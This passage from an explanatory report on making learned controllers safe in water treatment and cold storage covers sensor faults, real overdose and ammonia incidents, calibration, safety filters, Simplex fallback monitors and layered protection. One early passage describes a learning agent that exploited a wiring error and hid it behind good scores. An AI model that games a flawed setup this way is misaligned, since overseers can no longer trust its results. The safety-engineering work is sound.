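Liu's software filled missing values with zeros. To save bandwidth, it also did not transmit real zeros, so the receiving program could not tell a zero from a missing reading. The same communication fault could therefore make the water look perfectly clear or opaque, depending on which sensor dropped out. For filtered water, a turbidity of zero means perfect clarity, and Liu's later scoring formula gives it no penalty. The organic-carbon sensor reports the percentage of light that passes through the water, so a zero means opaque water, and the formula penalizes the agent 50 points.

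A rule for removing noise had a more serious weakness. To steady the agent's score, the software kept a running average of turbidity and ignored any reading more than 0.054 NTU away from it. If the average is 0.05 NTU and a filter failure suddenly raises the turbidity to 0.5 NTU, the rule discards the new reading as noise. Since discarded readings do not change the average, the rule keeps discarding them for as long as the water stays that cloudy, and the software would go on scoring the agent as if the water were clear. The rule would accept a false reading of zero, because it is only 0.05 NTU from the average. Nobody was at risk, because the pilot sends its water to the drain. Engineers could fix the rule by making it accept a jump that lasts for several readings.

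Learning can also hide mistakes. In Liu's first experiment, the software wrote the agent's commands to the setpoint for the maximum permitted dose instead of the dose setpoint. The pump's speed depended on the ratio of the two, so the agent could still control it indirectly and learned its zero-dose policy anyway. The error could not be detected from its good scores. A learned controller could adapt to a badly scaled sensor in the same way, then fail when a technician corrects the scale.

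A dirty sensor causes a similar problem. Suppose a controller trains on records in which the analyser read 10% low, with laboratory samples as the true values. It learns to keep the reading at 0.9 mg/l so that the water stays at 1.0 mg/l. After somebody cleans the analyser, the controller still aims for a reading of 0.9, and the water now contains 10% less chlorine than intended.

Some learned models fill in missing sensor readings. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) tests a learned simulator by hiding some of its recent sensor data. A short outage of one sensor raised the simulator's errors by about 2% at most. The longest outage, which affected several sensors, raised errors by 6.3% for ammonium and 9.6% for nitrate. These are averages over 64 randomly chosen periods, so a filled-in value could be much further off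 during a storm and would still look plausible. A controller should therefore receive a marker with each estimated value and keep a larger safety margin when it uses that value.

The hardest error to notice is a model's reliance on a signal that usually accompanies the quantity of interest but can have other causes. *Unveiling the immoral ramp feature of dissolved oxygen signals* (Schneider, Torfs and Carbajal, 2026) examines a case from wastewater treatment, where bacteria use oxygen to convert ammonium. When the ammonium runs out, the bacteria need less oxygen, and the dissolved oxygen rises in a recognisable ramp. A soft sensor, meaning software that estimates one quantity from measurements of others, can look for this ramp instead of measuring ammonium. Drift and fouling hardly affect it because it uses the shape of the curve, not its absolute level. The method had worked in the laboratory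 and at a real plant.

However, sampling campaigns had found that the ramp used as a sign of low ammonium could also be caused by the aeration pattern or a shortage of alkalinity. Schneider and colleagues then analysed the equations of a standard treatment model and found eight variables, including the amounts of two kinds of bacteria, that could produce a ramp. In one simulated batch, one of the three ramps falsely indicated low ammonium. The analysis also identified operating conditions in which the ramp should be reliable, but experiments still have to confirm them. More test data from normal operation would not have settled whether the ramp could be trusted, because such data may never include the conditions that cause false ramps.

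### Overdoses and a burst refrigeration pipe

Official investigations show how wrong readings and wrong assumptions turn into harm. All the plants below used conventional controls, with no learned controller.

The clearest case resembles the stuck analyser example. *Glassford Service Reservoir Chlorine overdose*, an incident summary from Scotland's drinking-water regulator (DWQR), describes a reservoir where a pump adds chlorine to treated water. On 2 October 2018, because of a fault, staff switched the pump to a mode that adjusts the dose to reach a chlorine setpoint. The next day, low-chlorine alarms brought an operator to the site. The measuring cell was correctly reading 0.7 mg/l, but an unexplained scaling error caused the dosing controller to receive a reading of 0 mg/l, so it drove the pump to its cap of 90%.

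The operator found the signal missing, treated this as a broken instrument awaiting repair and asked the control centre to suppress further alarms, not realising that the pump was responding to the false zero. Staff on a planned visit discovered the overdose the following day. Too much chlorine had gone into the supply for about 18 hours. Samples showed 2.2 mg/l, the highest value the handheld meter could display, and the water company calculated that the true peak may have been 3.5 mg/l. DWQR also found that the pump was too large for the job and used undiluted chlorine solution, which made a large overdose easier.

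The Camino Real Regional Utility Authority in New Mexico adds acid to well water so that it can remove arsenic, then adds caustic soda to bring the pH back up. According to the New Mexico Environment Department's *Environment Department issues report highlighting systematic failures* (2024), staff had not calibrated the pH probes and missed erratic readings that began on 21 November 2023 and lasted for more than a week. The Durango Herald reports that the display showed a negative pH at one point. Only very strong acid has a pH below zero, so the reading could not be right for drinking water, but a controller that relied on it would keep adding caustic soda.

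Customers complained of "slimy water" on 28 November, but the utility did not fully investigate. A "do not drink" order was in effect from 1 to 6 December. Up to 1,484 gallons (about 5,600 litres) of caustic soda may have entered the water, but inspectors could not calculate the exact amount because the utility had kept too few records. They also found that the utility lacked alarms and automatic shutdowns for chemicals outside their acceptable range. A check that rejected impossible pH values and stopped the caustic pump would probably have prevented most of the overdose.

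In two fluoride overdoses, protective instruments had failed or were out of use. ProcessOnline's *Faulty flow switch and ignored alarm contribute to fluoride overdose* (2009) reports that an erratic flow switch and a high-fluoride alarm had been disabled at the North Pine plant in Queensland. Staff then shut down the treatment plant but left the fluoride dosing on. Two days later, an analyser went off its scale and triggered an alarm, which staff assumed was false because the plant was not running. According to the Associated Press (2020), an investigation blamed a 2019 overdose in Sandy, Utah, mainly on a faulty safety flow switch and a pump left in manual mode during a computer upgrade. KSL's *Investigation* reports that hundreds of people fell ill.

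The refrigeration case began with faulty control logic rather than a faulty sensor. The US Chemical Safety Board's bulletin *Key Lessons for Preventing Hydraulic Shock in Industrial Refrigeration Systems* (2015) describes an accident at Millard Refrigerated Services in Alabama in August 2010. After a power cut of more than seven hours, an operator cleared an alarm, which interrupted the defrosting of a blast freezer while its evaporator coil was still full of hot, high-pressure ammonia gas. A programming error allowed the control system to return to cooling without first releasing the pressure.

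The system opened the valves, and hot gas met cold liquid in the same pipe. The gas condensed suddenly, and the resulting shock burst the evaporator's pipework and a large pipe on the roof. More than 32,000 pounds of ammonia escaped, sending 32 people to hospital and contaminating eight million pounds of poultry and packaging. Nobody had found the error earlier because the normal defrost sequence always released the pressure first.

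The controller had acted on a wrong internal record of the plant's state. A learned controller with a memory of past readings could make the same kind of mistake after a restart, when that memory is empty or out of date. CSB recommends programming the system to treat any coil that was defrosting when the power failed as still under pressure, and to release that pressure before cooling resumes.

### Calibration and duplicate sensors

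The basic remedy is calibration, in which staff compare the sensor with a known standard and correct the difference. If an analyser drifts by 0.01 mg/l a day, weekly calibration keeps the error below about 0.07 mg/l. Checking at two values lets staff distinguish a bias from a wrong gain, which a check at a single value cannot do. An analyser that shows 0.8 in a 1.0 mg/l standard may be subtracting 0.2 or multiplying by 0.8. If the technician adds 0.2 but the fault is in the gain, the analyser will show 1.8 mg/l when the true value is 2.0.

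The reference instrument also has a limited range. The handheld meter at Glassford could not show more than 2.2 mg/l. Richmond Free Press' *VDH faults Richmond over fluoride error at water plant* reports that equipment at the plant in Richmond, Virginia, could measure fluoride only up to 2.0 mg/l, while data from neighbouring Chesterfield County showed a peak of 3.86 mg/l. Manual checks also help only if staff make them often enough. DWQR's *Afton WTW Orthophosphoric acid dosing* describes a Scottish plant where dosing stopped in December 2020 and a faulty tank alarm gave no warning. It took 16 days before a bench test showed that the water contained no phosphate.

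Duplicate sensors can catch a fault between calibrations. A disagreement between two sensors reveals a fault, but not which sensor is wrong. With three, the controller can use two-out-of-three voting or take the middle value. If the analysers read 0.80, 1.00 and 1.02 mg/l, the middle value is 1.00, and the faulty 0.80 reading does not affect the dose.

Suppose each sensor is wrong 1% of the time. If the faults are independent, at least two of the three are wrong together only 0.03% of the time:

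$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx0.0003$$

If one fault in ten affects all three sensors at once, the figure rises to about 0.12%, and adding more sensors of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.1%. Three analysers on one blocked sample pipe will give the same wrong reading, as will three probes in the cold air from the evaporator. At Glassford, the fault lay between the sensor and the controller, so extra cells sharing that connection might not have helped. It is better to use different instruments in different places, with separate wiring. If a safeguard relies on the controller's only sensor, one fault can likewise affect both.

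### Mass balances and soft sensors

A mass-balance check compares a reading with the amount of material entering and leaving. Suppose a plant treats 100 m³ of water an hour and the water normally consumes 0.3 mg/l of chlorine. To leave a residual of 1.0 mg/l, the pump has to add 1.3 mg/l, or 130 g an hour. If the analyser reads 20% low, the controller raises the true residual to 1.25 mg/l, which takes 155 g an hour. The analyser still shows 1.0 mg/l, so the water appears to consume 0.55 mg/l instead of 0.3.

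A difference between the chlorine residual expected from the dosing pump's output and the residual measured justifies an alarm, but it does not prove that the analyser is wrong, because warmer or dirtier water also consumes more chlorine. The check works best for gross errors, such as a residual reading of zero for hours while the pump runs at 90%. In a cold store, engineers can similarly compare the heat that the compressors remove with the change in room temperature, though open doors and warm deliveries make the result less reliable.

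A balance also needs trustworthy measurements. In Oxford, Massachusetts, a faulty valve let about eight gallons of undiluted potassium hydroxide into the treatment plant's pipework, and the plant's pH probe did not detect the rise, according to WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation*. The pH reached 11 at one point in the distribution system, compared with a normal 7 to 7.5. A balance based on the level in the chemical tank could have caught the leak, but one based on the commanded dose would have missed it. Flow meters also fail. Hot 103 reports that in February 2024, one at a Camino Real plant showed no flow while water was running through it. The plant used that meter to calculate its chemical doses.

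Soft sensors extend the same idea to relationships that are hard to write as a balance. Luca and colleagues use principal component analysis to learn how a plant's measurements normally move together, and raise an alarm when new readings break the pattern. A second method then tries to identify the type of fault. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) describes a reinforcement-learning controller that receives a temperature selected with the help of neural networks, so that it can keep working when a sensor fails.

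A soft sensor is useful for checking a physical sensor but risky as a replacement for it. If it is trained on records from a biased analyser, it reproduces the bias. If it shares inputs with the controller, one fault can affect both. It also becomes outdated after maintenance or a change in the raw material, and *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that new samples and retraining can take hours or days. The paper proposes using a language model to read shift logs and maintenance records and apply a small correction in the meantime. The correction has a fixed limit, and the system returns to the original estimate when the records are unclear or the signals conflict.

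Deliberately falsified readings are harder to catch than ordinary faults, because whoever alters them can choose plausible values. Voting and soft sensors offer little protection if all the signals pass through the same compromised network. A measurement that does not use that network, such as a manual sample or a reading from a separate local instrument, is more useful.

The controller still has to act after a check fails. For the coil at Millard, it was clearly safer to assume the coil was pressurised. Chlorine dosing has no safe default, since a false low reading can cause an overdose and a false high one can leave germs alive. A reasonable response is to stop the integral term from growing, hold the last dose that passed the checks for a short, fixed time, and call an operator to take a sample. How long the plant can hold that dose depends on how quickly the raw water is changing.

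## Limits, fallbacks and operators that do not depend on the learned controller

At the Glassford reservoir, a smaller pump would have limited the chlorine overdose whatever the controller commanded. A learned controller can likewise make mistakes without causing disaster if something simpler limits the harm. Engineers then need their strongest evidence for the simpler part, which is far easier to test than a neural network.

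### Limits in the equipment

The size of a pump determines the highest concentration it can produce:

$$c_{\max}=\frac{m_{\max}}{Q}$$

Here $m_{\max}$ is the most chlorine the pump can add in an hour and $Q$ is the hourly flow of water. A pump that adds at most 500 g an hour to a flow of 100 m³ an hour cannot raise the dose above 5 mg/l. If the flow drops to 20 m³ an hour at night, the same pump can reach 25 mg/l, so the local controller should lower the pump's speed limit in proportion to the flow. Halving the strength of the chlorine solution also halves the maximum dose. A small pump does not protect against too little chlorine, so the plant also needs a standby pump or a valve that keeps poorly treated water from leaving.

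An interlock is a device or circuit that stops or limits equipment regardless of what the main controller commands. For example, a flow switch can cut the power to a dosing pump when no water is moving. The fluoride overdose at North Pine happened while such a switch was out of use. In a cold store, a separate thermostat can start the compressors if the room reaches 7 °C, and another can cut the power to the defrost heaters.

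Designers have to choose carefully what an interlock does. If it stops the chlorine pump whenever the analyser reads too high, a false high reading will leave the water without disinfectant. Closing the outlet valve as well keeps that water from customers, but the tanks downstream must then hold enough to maintain the supply.

The permitted range for a setpoint can vary with conditions. For coagulant, it can depend on the turbidity of the raw water, which avoids using one range wide enough for both winter and the spring thaw. In the earlier dosing example, operators used 20 mg/l on clear days and 40 mg/l in storms. The local controller could accept 15–30 mg/l when the raw water is below 10 NTU and 35–60 mg/l when it is above 40 NTU, with other ranges in between. It would then reject a cut to 20 mg/l during a storm.

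A limit on the rate of change gives people time to notice a mistake. If the coagulant dose can fall by only 2 mg/l an hour, a cut from 40 to 20 mg/l takes ten hours, and the filtered water begins to show the effect after about half an hour. The plant can allow faster increases, because a storm may require them and the damage from too much coagulant builds up slowly.

### A safety filter for chlorine

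A safety filter is software that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead outside safe limits. Chlorine dosing provides a simple example. Water consumes part of the chlorine that the plant adds, an amount called the demand, and the rest is the residual:

$$\text{residual}=\text{dose}-\text{demand}$$

Suppose the chlorine demand lies between 1 and 2 mg/l and the residual must stay between 0.5 and 4 mg/l. If the demand is 2 mg/l, the dose must be at least 2.5 mg/l to leave enough chlorine. If the demand is 1 mg/l, the dose can be at most 5 mg/l. Any dose from 2.5 to 5 mg/l is therefore safe for any demand in that range.

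If the learned controller proposes a dose of 3 mg/l, the filter passes it on unchanged, but it raises 1.8 mg/l to 2.5 mg/l and lowers 7 mg/l to 5 mg/l. The filter doesn't need any information about how the controller chose the dose, so it would also correct an out-of-range dose that an operator typed by mistake.

The range of safe doses shrinks as the demand becomes less certain:

| Possible demand (mg/l) | Lowest safe dose (mg/l) | Highest safe dose (mg/l) |
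|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1–3 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 1–4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1–5 | 5.5 | 5.0, so no dose is safe |

If the demand may reach 5 mg/l, no dose is provably safe. A dose of 5 mg/l could leave no residual, and a dose of 5.5 mg/l could leave a residual of 4.5 mg/l. The plant then needs another response, such as testing a sample to narrow down the demand, taking in less water, blending in cleaner water from another source, or holding the treated water in a tank until a test confirms the residual.

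If the plant has to keep supplying water in the meantime, somebody should decide in advance which limit can be broken. The EPA says that exceeding 4 mg/l of chlorine can cause irritation and stomach discomfort, whereas water without chlorine may carry live bacteria and viruses, so 5.5 mg/l looks like the better emergency dose.

This calculation assumes that the pump delivers exactly what the filter commands. If the pump may deliver 10% more or less, the safe range for a demand of 1–2 mg/l narrows to about 2.8–4.5 mg/l, and no dose is safe for a demand of 1–4 mg/l.

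The demand range also has to come from sources other than the learned controller, such as laboratory tests and the worst days on record. If the controller's model supplies the range, one error in that model can produce both a bad dose and a filter that accepts it.

### Fallback controllers and the Simplex architecture

In a cold store, a command that is harmless at first can make a later temperature excursion unavoidable. Switching off a compressor hardly warms the room in the first minute, but if the compressor must then stay off for an hour, the room may exceed its temperature limit before the plant can cool it again. The check on each command therefore has to establish that the plant could still keep the room within its limit afterwards.

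The Simplex architecture pairs the learned controller with a simpler, trusted fallback controller that takes over when the learned one could cause harm. A monitor decides which of the two controls the plant. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the design began as a way to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software safely. Engineers have since adapted it to deep learning and reinforcement learning.

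The fallback does not have to do everything the learned controller can. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For example, a thermostat that wastes electricity is good enough if it keeps the food cold until an engineer arrives. Luo and colleagues used the building's existing rules as the fallback in their cooling trials.

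A fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safety controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. The untrusted controller in such a design can be a human pilot.

Deciding when to switch is harder, and *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls it the key challenge in designing a Simplex system. The monitor must act while the fallback can still prevent harm. For a cold room with a limit of 8 °C, the switching temperature is

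$$T_{\text{switch}}=8-v\,t-e$$

where $v$ is how fast the room can warm, $t$ is the time before the fallback stops the warming, and $e$ is the largest likely sensor error. Suppose the monitor checks every 10 minutes, the compressors need 20 minutes to start, and the room goes on warming for another 30. If the room warms by 1 °C an hour and the sensor may read 0.5 °C too low, the monitor must switch at 6.5 °C. If a warm delivery could raise the temperature by 3 °C an hour, it must switch at 4.5 °C. A learned controller that aims for 5 °C would then almost never be in charge, so the owner would need faster compressors or a different procedure for deliveries.

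A more elaborate monitor calculates every state the system could reach in the near future. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, the safety controller takes over when an autonomous vehicle's possible positions overlap an obstacle or another vehicle's possible positions. A cold-store monitor could similarly use the largest plausible heat load to calculate the highest temperature a room might reach.

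Engineers also have to decide when the learned controller may resume control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional design in which the fallback stays in control permanently, and proposes a version that can return control to the learned controller and retrain it during operation. A cold store could wait until the room has stayed below 5 °C for an hour before returning control, so that the two controllers do not alternate every few minutes. Retraining is riskier, because the new version has not passed the tests that the old one did. It would be safer to keep the fallback in control until engineers find out why the monitor switched to it.

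Engineers usually verify the fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace this step. One case study used model predictive control to coordinate robots, and another used neural networks to prevent collisions between F-16 aircraft. Both systems stayed safe even though their controllers occasionally produced unsafe commands. The architecture could help a plant whose best fallback is itself complicated. For chlorine, though, a fixed dose per cubic metre of water is a more practical fallback, because an operator can check it with a calculator.

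A simple fallback still needs maintenance. A fixed dose that suited clear January water may be far too low during the spring thaw, and nobody will notice while the learned controller is running. The fallback may also use the same faulty sensors as the learned controller. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a drone design in which both controllers receive all the necessary sensor data. If a water treatment plant copied this arrangement with a single chlorine analyser, a false reading could make both the learned controller and its fallback dose incorrectly.

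### Guarantees relative to a trusted controller

A plant can let the learned controller depart from the trusted one by a limited amount, instead of switching between the two. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for pumping water into rooftop tanks. The learned controller pumps more when electricity is cheap and clean. But the tanks also supply water for fighting fires, so they should stay close to half full.

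Yang and colleagues give each hour a risk score that grows with the square of the tank's distance from half full and the square of the energy used. At every hour $h$, the total so far must satisfy

$$R_h\le(1+\lambda)\,R_h^{\dagger}$$

where $R_h$ is the actual total, $R_h^{\dagger}$ is the total that the trusted controller would have reached, and $\lambda$ is the extra risk that the owner accepts. With $\lambda=0.4$, the actual risk can be at most 40% higher than the trusted controller's.

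A fixed blend of the two controllers cannot guarantee this. Even if the learned command has a weight of only 20%, a bad enough command will push the blend past any limit. Checking only the current hour can also fail. The software simulates the trusted controller on a virtual tank with the same water use to find out what it would have done. Suppose the virtual tank is half full, at 40 m³, while the real one has fallen to 30 m³. In the next hour, the real tank's level adds $10^2=100$ points (with a weight of 1) because it is 10 m³ below half full, and the virtual tank's level adds none. If the real controller has already used up its allowance, every command now breaks the limit.

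The method therefore keeps part of the allowance in reserve, and the reserve grows with the square of the difference between the two tanks. If the learned command fits within the rest of the allowance, the pumps carry it out. Otherwise, the software moves it towards the trusted command until it fits. Yang and colleagues prove that an acceptable command always exists and that the limit holds for any sequence of water use, however bad the learned controller is.

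They tested the method in simulation with a year of demand for 20 buildings. The trusted controller was a simple algorithm that uses no forecasts. The last column comes from a test with random noise added to the water demand:

| Controller | Average energy cost | Worst risk ratio | Worst risk ratio, noisy demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | $7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Learned | $6,169 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
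| Combined, $\lambda=0.4$ | $6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| Combined, $\lambda=0.8$ | $6,690 | 3.40 | 5.68 |

With $\lambda=0.4$, the combined controller always stayed within its limit and kept about 40% of the learned controller's savings. Its worst risk ratio was less than half the learned controller's.

The guarantee is relative to the trusted controller and sets no minimum water level, so if the trusted controller would nearly empty the tank on some day, the combined one may too. It also applies to a running total, so a quiet morning can offset a worse hour in the evening. For chlorine, an hour without disinfectant should not be acceptable even if the rest of the day went well. The proof assumes that the software receives the true water level and has a correct formula for how pumping changes it. The guarantee therefore covers a bad learned controller but not a stuck level sensor, and the tank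 would still need a separate float switch that starts the pump when the level is low.

In refrigeration, the EDRC project's learned scheduler similarly builds on a plant's existing controls to speed up learning, and includes constraints intended to prevent food from spoiling while the scheduler learns. The researchers next plan to test it on a detailed simulator from CrossnoKaye, a refrigeration-control company. UCSB's *Modernizing the Cold Chain* describes a US project in which CrossnoKaye and the warehouse operator Lineage Logistics are also partners. UCSB reports that learned control could cut operating costs by up to 22% without compromising storage safety. It says the methods have built-in safety guarantees but does not state what they guarantee.

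Building a learned controller on existing controls makes a store safer only if those controls still constrain it. If a thermostat is set to 4 °C and the learned controller can change the setpoint by at most 1 °C, the setpoint never exceeds 5 °C, even if the learning goes badly wrong. But if the existing controls are only a starting point for training, the trained policy may behave very differently from them.

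### Counting independent layers

Engineers often combine several layers of protection, and industrial safety standards ask for them. Suppose a learned controller issues one dangerous command a year. An automatic shutdown fails to stop it 1 time in 100, and when that happens, operators fail to respond correctly to an alarm 1 time in 10. If these failures are independent, the rate of harmful events is

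$$1\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{10}=\frac{1}{1{,}000}\ \text{per year}$$

or one event in 1,000 years. No single layer has to be very reliable to achieve this.

Now suppose that the controller, the shutdown and the alarm all use the same chlorine analyser, and that one dangerous command in ten results from a fault in it. For example, if the analyser shows only a fifth of the true value, the display stays at 1 mg/l while the water contains 5 mg/l. Neither the shutdown nor the alarm responds, because their reading looks normal. The rate becomes

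$$0.9\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}+0.1\times1\approx0.101\ \text{per year}$$

or about one event in ten years. A single shared fault has made the plant 100 times less safe than the first calculation suggested. Making the shutdown ten times more reliable would hardly help, because almost all the remaining events come from the analyser. If the shutdown has its own analyser, with its own sample pipe and wiring, the rate falls to about 0.0019 per year, or one event in roughly 530 years, even if the alarm still uses the shared one.

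The other numbers in the estimate also need checking, including the assumed rate of one dangerous command a year. A learned controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, and one that handles the spring thaw badly may issue dangerous commands for days. At 20 dangerous commands a year, the original estimate of 1,000 years falls to 50.

The reliability of the shutdown depends on how often staff test it, because a failed shutdown valve may go unnoticed until somebody needs it. If the valve fails about once in 50 years and staff test it every year, each failure lasts half a year on average before a test finds it, so the valve is out of action about 1% of the time. Testing it only every five years raises this to about 5%.

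### The attack on French supermarket refrigeration

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French shops and raised the temperatures of refrigerators and freezers. No learned controller was involved, but a faulty software update to a widely used one could also send harmful commands from one source to many sites at once.

News reports give different numbers of affected sites, partly because they count different things. Tahiti Infos' *Des supermarchés français touchés par une cyberattaque inédite de leurs installations frigorifiques* (2026) lists the figures chains confirmed on the first day: at least 300 Intermarché and Netto stores, fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores, 80 Carrefour stores, about 30 Monoprix stores and several E.Leclerc stores, or roughly 500 in total. The finance minister then told Parliament that about 700 of France's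 10,000 supermarkets were affected. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* cites a later report by French agencies that also gave 700, but as the number of commercial sites targeted, including butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. The total was therefore probably about 700 sites of all kinds, most of them supermarkets.

Coopérative U reported that the cyberattack affected 80 of its 2,000 stores, and most of those 80 kept their refrigeration working, according to The Korea Times' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French gov't says* (2026).

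Hackers heated refrigerators at about 150 Intermarché stores to 50 °C over six hours, according to The Korea Times' *Hackers heat French supermarket fridges, sparking fires and spoiling food*. Gulf News' *French retailers forced to discard fresh, frozen food after refrigeration systems hacked* reports 80 °C at one store. At least 15 fires broke out. In Gradignan, near Bordeaux, the store manager thinks the attack began at about 11 pm. Nobody noticed until 4 am, when a delivery driver found the stockroom flooded because the heat had set off the sprinklers, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*.

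The head of Intermarché put the losses at tens of millions of euros nationwide, but nobody has published a final total. Losses varied greatly between stores. Two supermarkets in Alsace lost stock worth €270,000 between them, according to Cybernews' *Hackers turn up supermarket fridges to 50°C, threatening millions in food losses*. KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports that French officials blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards in November and that Iran denied it.

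Press reports do not establish whether the stores had separate thermostats, heater cut-outs or temperature alarms, or how most of the affected Coopérative U stores kept their food cold. Whatever limits the worst-hit stores had did not stop food cabinets from reaching 50 °C. No food refrigerator needs to be that warm, so a cut-out that disconnects every source of heat well below that temperature would not interfere with normal operation. The cut-out has to be outside the supervisory computer, in a circuit that no remote command can change.

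A temperature alarm also needs its own sensor. RWTA's *When the Temperature Says Everything is Fine…But It Isn't* describes a test by security researchers in which a refrigerator warmed up while its display continued to show a normal temperature. *Σούπερ μάρκετ* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that after the attacks the security company CyberPax advised Greek supermarkets to install temperature sensors that do not depend on the controller, and to find out who would notice within an hour if a setpoint changed at half past midnight.

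The layer calculation changes when many sites share a controller. If 700 stores each had an excursion once in 1,000 years on average, independently of one another, the chain would expect one about every 17 months. But a faulty update sent to every store could cause excursions in all 700 on the same night, with too few technicians and too little spare cold storage to save the food. The owner can reduce this risk by updating a few stores first and waiting several weeks before updating the rest.

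### Operators as a layer of protection

Operators can prevent harm only if they notice a problem, understand it and act on it in time. In the supermarket model described earlier, food warms towards the air temperature with a time constant of about 11 minutes. If the air starts at 3 °C and warms by 10 °C an hour, the food passes the 8 °C legal limit after about 41 minutes. At Gradignan, nobody noticed the problem for about five hours. An alarm on a separate sensor could have gone off well within the 41 minutes, but somebody would still have had to get there and restore the cooling.

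A faster warning does not always save the stock. According to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*, monitoring teams alerted the manager of an Intermarché store in Normandy to unusual temperatures one morning, but when he arrived, the freezers were at 40 °C and he threw away €3,000 worth of products.

Staff at the French blood service were better able to respond when another attack hit their refrigeration in November. They noticed the temperature spikes quickly and moved some of the blood to other cold-storage units. TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* reports no serious consequences. An alarm is much more useful if staff have a response ready that does not depend on the failed controller.

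Operators can notice a problem and still misunderstand it. At Glassford, the operator who took the false zero for a broken instrument also asked the control centre to suppress further alarms, so one mistaken diagnosis disabled two layers of protection. At North Pine, staff dismissed a correct alarm because the plant was not running. A learned controller could make diagnosis harder because it may combine dozens of readings. When it hands over control, the display should show the last dose that passed the checks, the current sensor readings and the limit that triggered the handover.

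Frequent false alarms make such mistakes more likely. Drayton Valley has 185 sensors whose readings vary. If each one raised a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, operators would receive more than four a day, or about 1,600 a year. If a dangerous event occurs once a year, an operator who assumes every alarm is false will almost always be right. Waiting until a fault has lasted 30 minutes would remove many false alarms but would use up most of the 41 minutes in the refrigeration example. It is better to reserve the loudest alarm for a few conditions that always require action, such as food air above 7 °C, and to send the rest to a maintenance list.

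Operators may also lose the skill they need to take over. Suppose the spring thaw brings 20 days a year on which coagulant dosing is difficult, and a learned controller handles 19 of them. Staff who used to practise on all 20 days now practise only on the one that was too difficult for the controller. New staff may never have dosed muddy water by hand.

The incidents show how supervision can fail but not how often it does, because investigators rarely report on alarms that operators handled well. The layer calculation's figure of 1 failure in 10 is therefore an assumption, and a plant should test it with unannounced drills, including some at night. If operators failed half the time, the calculated rate would rise from one event in 1,000 years to one in 200.

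Regular manual operation would help operators keep their skills. A water plant could let them set the dose by jar test one day in ten, including some days during the thaw. The plant would lose about a tenth of the savings, but its records would contain more varied doses for the next version of the controller to learn from.

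## Testing and proof before the controller takes over

The calculation for layers of protection used an assumed rate of one dangerous command a year from the learned controller. Plant operators need evidence for a figure like that before they hand over control, and they have to collect most of it without putting food or water at risk. They usually test the controller on old records and simulators first, then run it in the plant without carrying out its commands, and then let it act within narrow limits.

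### Replaying old records

In a replay, engineers feed recorded sensor readings to the controller in order and note which commands it would have sent. A replay requires few resources and can cover every storm and thaw in the records. It shows whether the software crashes when readings are missing, how often the controller would command a dose outside the permitted range, and where its commands differ from the operators'.

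Replaying recorded data cannot show what the controller's own commands would have done. For example, if the controller proposes no coagulant during a storm, the next recorded readings still show clear water because the operators had dosed it.

Statisticians can partly get around this by giving more weight to records in which the operators happened to do what the new controller would have done:

$$\hat C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid s_i)}\,c_i$$

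Here $\hat C$ is the estimated average cost under the new controller, and $s_i$, $a_i$ and $c_i$ are the state, action and cost of recorded decision $i$. The new controller would choose that action with probability $\pi$, and the operators chose it with probability $\pi_0$.

Suppose the records contain 200 storm decisions. Operators chose 40 mg/l of coagulant in 190 of them and 30 mg/l in ten, and the new controller would always choose 30 mg/l. The ten matching decisions get a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 each, and the other 190 get zero. The estimate then depends on only ten decisions, which may be unusual, perhaps because a jar test had shown that less coagulant would be enough. If operators had never chosen 30 mg/l, there would be no matching decisions to reweight.

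Harm that builds up over several decisions is even harder to estimate. If the harm appears only after six low doses in a row, and operators chose the low dose 5% of the time, independently each time, only one in 64 million six-dose sequences would consist entirely of low doses.

### What simulators represent and leave out

A simulator can respond to commands that nobody has tried. EPANET, which Monsia and colleagues used in their chlorination study, first calculates how water flows through a network of pipes. The water entering each junction must equal the water leaving it or consumed there, and the pressure lost along a pipe depends on the flow. EPANET then calculates how chlorine moves with the water and reacts. Users supply the pipe properties, water demand and reaction rates.

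The simulation starts with treated water, so it cannot show how a coagulant dose affects a filter. Sensor faults occur only if the tester adds them. The scenarios in the chlorination study used one fixed network and lasted only three days, which is too short for slow damage such as pipe corrosion to appear. Monsia and colleagues name the lack of simulations lasting months or years as a weakness of their training.

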